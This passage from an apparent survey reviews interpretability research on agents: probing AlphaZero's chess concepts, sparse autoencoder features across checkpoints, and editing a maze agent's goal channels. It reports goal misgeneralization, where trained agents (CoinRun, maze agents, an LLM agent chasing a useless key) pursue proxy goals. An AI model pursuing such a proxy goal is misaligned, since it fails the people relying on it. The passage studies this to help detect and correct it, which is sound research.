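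The robot's experience also changes with its skills. Once it stops spilling coffee, its recent recordings contain no spills, and a spill feature would seem to have died even if the network had kept it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that features from two autoencoders should come to match as their training data grow, provided, among other conditions, that both sets of data come from the same population. A developing robot breaks that condition every time it learns to do something new. The engineer would need a fixed set of recordings for comparison. It would have to contain many more spills than the robot normally meets, because under Stecher and colleagues' rule, a feature that is active in one image out of a thousand doesn't count as alive.

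Many of a robot's variables are continuous, such as the tilt of a cup or the angle of a joint. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle. The autoencoders learned many features, each active on a short arc, and the arcs became shorter when more features were available. A cup's tilt could therefore seem to split into a dozen features when only the autoencoder's size had changed. The effect disappeared for some other shapes, and Michaud and colleagues don't know how common it is in real networks. Engineers can at least keep the size fixed and compare the whole group of tilt features across checkpoints, instead of following one arc.

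Matching features is harder still when the robot's body changes. The method of He and colleagues needs only weights, not inputs, which could help when a robot gets a new camera, but it depends on each row of the output matrix belonging to the same token throughout training. A robot's output rows correspond across checkpoints only while its motors stay the same. If a three-fingered gripper replaces a two-fingered one, the new gripper's rows don't correspond to the old one's. The engineer would then have to compare features by their effects on what the robot does in the kitchen. If removing a feature made the old robot tilt a full cup, and removing its supposed successor makes the new robot do the same, that is better evidence of a match than any similarity between the two features' directions.

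## Finding concepts and goals inside trained agents

Removing a feature to see how an agent's behaviour changes is an *intervention*. Researchers more often begin with *probing*, because it requires only recordings of the agent's internal activity and labels for some property of each situation. Several groups have used one or both methods on agents that learned by acting, but few have tracked a concept or goal while the agent was still learning.

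### Reading a property and testing whether the agent uses it

A linear probe gives each number in the activity z a weight and adds a constant:

g(z) = w · z + b

Training adjusts w and b until g(z) matches the labels. The researcher then tests the probe on situations that were not in its training data.

Suppose the kitchen robot's activity has two coordinates. The first measures how far the cup tilts and the second how full it is, and the robot slows down whenever the first is above 0.5. A probe with w = (0, 1) reads the coffee level perfectly, yet the robot ignores that level when it chooses its speed. An engineer can test this by intervening on the second coordinate, raising it from "half full" to "full". If the robot keeps the same speed, then the speed doesn't depend on that coordinate. Similarly, a probe could read whether a subject was singular or plural from the language model's activity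 before the model could use that information to choose the right verb.

A probe can also read the wrong property. If every full cup in the recordings is blue, a probe for "full" may respond to the colour, and held-out recordings from the same kitchen won't reveal the mistake.

Interventions are a stronger test, but they are hard to do cleanly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so a researcher can't change whether the queen can be captured without changing something else. Researchers can edit the network's activity instead of the board, but the edited activity may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and the network's output may then make no sense.

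### Chess concepts during AlphaZero's training

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead. The rules of chess define winning, so AlphaZero's objective kept its meaning however much the network's representation changed. This makes it a good case for studying how concepts develop, but not how an objective loses its meaning as the representation changes.

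McGrath and colleagues collected human chess concepts that a program can calculate for any position. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written formula for judging positions, and they wrote another 116 themselves. They then trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many checkpoints over a million training steps. They scored most probes by

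r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value of the concept, g is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They used the same positions from human games throughout, so a change in score had to come from the network.

Many concepts became easier to read starting at about step 32,000. Stockfish's overall score for a position was almost unreadable at first, started to emerge after step 16,000, and could be read with an r² above 0.75 by step 64,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

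To find out which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's own ratings, the researchers also predicted those ratings from the concepts. Material, the value of the pieces each side has left, became a useful predictor around step 16,000. King safety, threats and piece mobility followed from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners learn.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between successive checkpoints before seeing any of these results. He thought the network at step 32,000 beat the one at 16,000 because it understood material, and that the next improvement, up to step 64,000, came mainly from a better understanding of king safety. His judgment matched the measurements, which makes it less likely that the concepts could be read from the network but weren't used in its play. The evidence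 is still indirect, because nobody removed a concept from the network to see whether its play got worse.

Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to read in an early layer of the trained network and much harder to read in later ones. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. An engineer tracking a robot's concepts this way who probed only the last layer might wrongly conclude that a concept had vanished.

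In 12 extreme errors, a probe for Stockfish's evaluation rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take them into account. An engineer could examine a spill probe's errors in the same way to check whether the robot groups situations differently from the people who labelled them.

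Because the researchers trained new probes at every checkpoint, their results show when a concept was readable but not whether a probe from an earlier checkpoint would still have worked. Networks that share concepts can still choose different moves. In one standard opening, two of four training runs strongly preferred a knight move, with probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent, while the other two preferred a pawn move, with 89 and 86 per cent. Chess theory rates the moves about equally, so neither preference was wrong, but a list of a network's concepts would not have predicted which move it preferred.

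### Concepts beyond human play

Probing requires someone to name the concept first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might lack. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and weaker lines that it rejects. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that separates them at every depth t:

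v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activity in a rejected one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

To find difficult ideas, they used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then filtered the vectors in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier checkpoint that rarely chose AlphaZero's moves in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. The concept was teachable if this student then did better on other positions of the same kind. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
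- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each vector from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and from its activity on human games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which eliminated another 27.1 per cent of those left.

The novelty filter compares human games with AlphaZero's own games, and both sets are passed through AlphaZero's network, so it can't measure how people represent a position. A grandmaster may also know an idea that rarely occurs in recorded play.

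Schut and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors affect AlphaZero's play. When they pushed the network's activity towards vectors for known strategic themes, it solved more puzzles on those themes. The improvement was largest for the vectors that had separated positions most accurately. This is causal evidence that the vectors affect play, but for themes people had already labelled, not for the newly discovered concepts.

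Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn those concepts. Four of the world's best players, including Kramnik, first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to the following numbers of puzzles.

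| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four players improved, and their comments suggest that they understood many of the plans. One player missed every puzzle on a concept that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, and later solved two of the four new ones. But the numbers are small, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Unlike the student network, the players had no comparison with random positions, so some of their improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general.

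### What teaching can reveal about an objective

The study is encouraging for alignment because people learned to use some of a machine's concepts from examples, without anyone putting those concepts into words. An engineer could try the same with a robot that has rebuilt its states, by having people study scenes that the robot now treats as spills and then predict how it will classify new ones. If they can't learn to predict this, the robot's category probably no longer matches any that they know.

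The task is easier in chess than it would be in a kitchen, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters see the same board, can make the same moves and win by the same rules. The grandmasters had to learn only new ways to win. Even so, their goals differed from AlphaZero's in some ways. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and gains nothing by winning quickly. People often simplify a good position to finish the game safely, or complicate an equal one in the hope that their opponent will make a mistake.

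A high score would also leave some dangers undetected. The puzzles were clear examples of each concept, but safety rules often depend on borderline cases, such as coffee in the saucer. People can also learn to predict the robot's wrong classifications as easily as its right ones. If they learn that it ignores puddles on dark floors, they can predict its behaviour even though it still doesn't do what they asked.

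Grandmasters also needed a long time for each puzzle, so nobody could repeat such a test after every nightly rebuild. Schut and colleagues' use of an earlier checkpoint suggests a quicker first step, in which the robot's previous version would learn from scenes that the new version has classified. People would then examine the categories that the previous version can't learn.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

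The rules of chess specify AlphaZero's goal, and its play clearly serves that goal. Other agents have received a correct reward but learned to pursue something else. An engineer who finds a robot pursuing the wrong thing has to work out whether it learned the wrong goal or learned the right one, which a change in its representation then altered.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must avoid obstacles and collect a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

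Agents in mazes behaved similarly. One that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys even when it had more than it could use.

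The coin was always at the end of the CoinRun agent's training levels, so the agent could earn its reward without distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

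Designers can't always go back and change the training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there. This is closer to the situation of a developing robot, which keeps encountering new surroundings after people stop giving feedback.

Langosco and colleagues also showed why it is risky to infer an agent's goal from only one of its parts. Their agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest values to positions just before the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran through in all 114 cases.

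These experiments tested finished agents. They showed how different training levels lead to different goals, but didn't track how the wrong goal formed inside the network.

### Moving a maze agent's target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these maze agents. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path, which suggests that seeing the cheese nearby drew the agent towards it.

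About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used them, Mini and colleagues replaced their activity with activity from a different maze. If the channels mattered only because they tracked the cheese, this should have had no effect when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The replacement changed the agent's most likely move in 11 per cent of cases when the position was the same and in 40 per cent when it was different. The channels therefore carried mainly the position of the cheese and a little other information.

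The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value at a place they chose. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led directly to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

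Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting the agent's goal, but it could equally be described as giving the agent a false belief about where the cheese is. The edit changes where the agent goes, but not its tendency to approach cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The corresponding edit to the kitchen robot would make it treat a clean patch of floor as wet. That would help an engineer confirm how the robot represents spills, but it wouldn't make the robot give more weight to avoiding them.

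Subtracting the activity associated with the cheese made the agent less likely to seek it, but adding more of that activity didn't make the agent more likely to seek it. The researchers studied only the trained network, so they didn't test whether the subtraction would still work after further training.

### A goal whose pull changes during training

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, did follow a goal representation through training. Their agent receives one goal state g, such as a place in a maze, and no reward. It learns a vector ψ(s) for every state s, of length 1, and training gives similar vectors to states that tend to follow one another. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the agent acts as if each state paid a reward equal to its similarity to the goal:

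r(s) = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

This reward depends entirely on the agent's own representation, so it changes as the agent learns. At first, the agent represents nearly all states as similar to the goal. Suppose ψ(g) is (1, 0) and a nearby room's vector starts at (0.96, 0.28), which gives it a similarity of 0.96. The agent goes there and doesn't find the goal. Further training moves the room's vector towards (0, 1), its similarity falls towards 0, and the agent tries somewhere else. Once the agent has reached the goal, states on the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps using that path.

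The measurements fitted this account. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, the states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before its first successes and more similar afterwards.

Interventions also supported this. At several points in training, Bastankhah and colleagues placed the agent closer to the goal. It went to the nearest region that resembled the goal in its representation, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When they gave a patch of one room the goal's vector, the agent detoured to it. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector (a similarity of −1), the agent avoided that room during and after training.

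The change in representation helps this agent because it directs the search while the designer's goal state stays fixed. But someone who inspected the agent halfway through training could easily mistake an unexplored room for its goal. The experiment with the forbidden room suggests a way to build in a prohibition, though the researchers could identify that room by its position in the maze. For a prohibition such as "do not spill", an engineer would first need a reliable way to recognise the forbidden states.

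### Comparing behaviour with internal maps and rules

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have the wrong goal or a wrong picture of its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations.

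A small neural network used as a probe identified 75.7 per cent of the squares correctly on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. It located the agent and the goal to within about two squares but was much less reliable for walls. The better score is harder to interpret, because a more powerful probe can compute more of the answer itself rather than read it from the agent's representations. McGrath and colleagues used simple probes for that reason.

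On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor map, not from a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but about 87 per cent of all the model's moves fitted the real grid, compared with about 82.5 per cent for the reconstructed one. The probe's map is therefore at best an imprecise copy of the one the model uses.

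The interventions were less successful. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes worked, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all layers at once, at particular points in the text. The maze agent's target was much easier to move, so a method that works on a small network may not work on a large language model.

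The model also showed signs of a goal that nobody had given it. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans. A probe predicted the model's next move 66.5 per cent of the time from its activity just before it answered, but only 41.5 per cent of the time from its activity before it started to reason. The earlier activity was better for predicting long sequences. From it, a probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. They relate this to evidence of planning in other kinds of network, including *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement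 learning* by Bush and colleagues (2025), which concerns an agent that has no separate world model to plan with. Their study covers only the finished language model, whose goal came from the prompt, so it can't show how a goal develops through training.

A smaller study leaves less uncertainty about what an agent ought to represent. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to put coloured shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules. Each shape had a different correct bucket under each rule, so the agent could try one rule and switch to the other if the game rejected its move, and it learned to do this.

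The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activity and looked for features that matched known concepts. One feature was active when the agent opened by sending a circle to bucket 1, a move that is right under only one of the rules and succeeded about half the time. Features chosen for their precision covered 89 per cent of the decisions to which their concepts applied. But when any of the features chosen for a bucket was active, the agent picked that bucket only 51 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's actions, which makes it less surprising that its features matched them. The study used a finished agent and made no interventions, so it doesn't show that the agent relied on these features to infer the rule.

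### Reading and anchoring a world model

When a robot plans with a learned world model, researchers can also look for concepts in the model's latent. The failure classifier that Nakamura and colleagues trained on such a latent is a kind of probe. Their controller acts on the classifier's output, so the probe affects behaviour, although it could still be responding to something that accompanies a spill rather than to the spill itself. The reward predictor that kept up with a drifting latent was a similar probe, and researchers followed it through training.

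A world model also allows a more revealing intervention than most networks do. An engineer could change the latent along the direction that a probe associates with a full cup, then have the model predict what happens when the robot tilts the cup. If the predicted images show coffee on the floor and the robot chooses a gentler movement, the model has linked that direction to the right consequences and the planner is using it.

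Some designers build concepts into an agent instead of searching for them afterwards. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, make each agent in a team choose its actions using a small set of learned concepts. They warn that such concepts can drift into arbitrary codes, so they also train a decoder to reconstruct the agent's observations from its concepts.

This keeps information about the observation in the concepts, but it doesn't fix what each concept means. Two concepts could swap places, like the two confidence values for the coffee cup, and the reconstruction would be just as accurate if the decoder changed to match. With a frozen decoder, such a swap would cause reconstruction errors, at least for concepts that affect the reconstruction differently.
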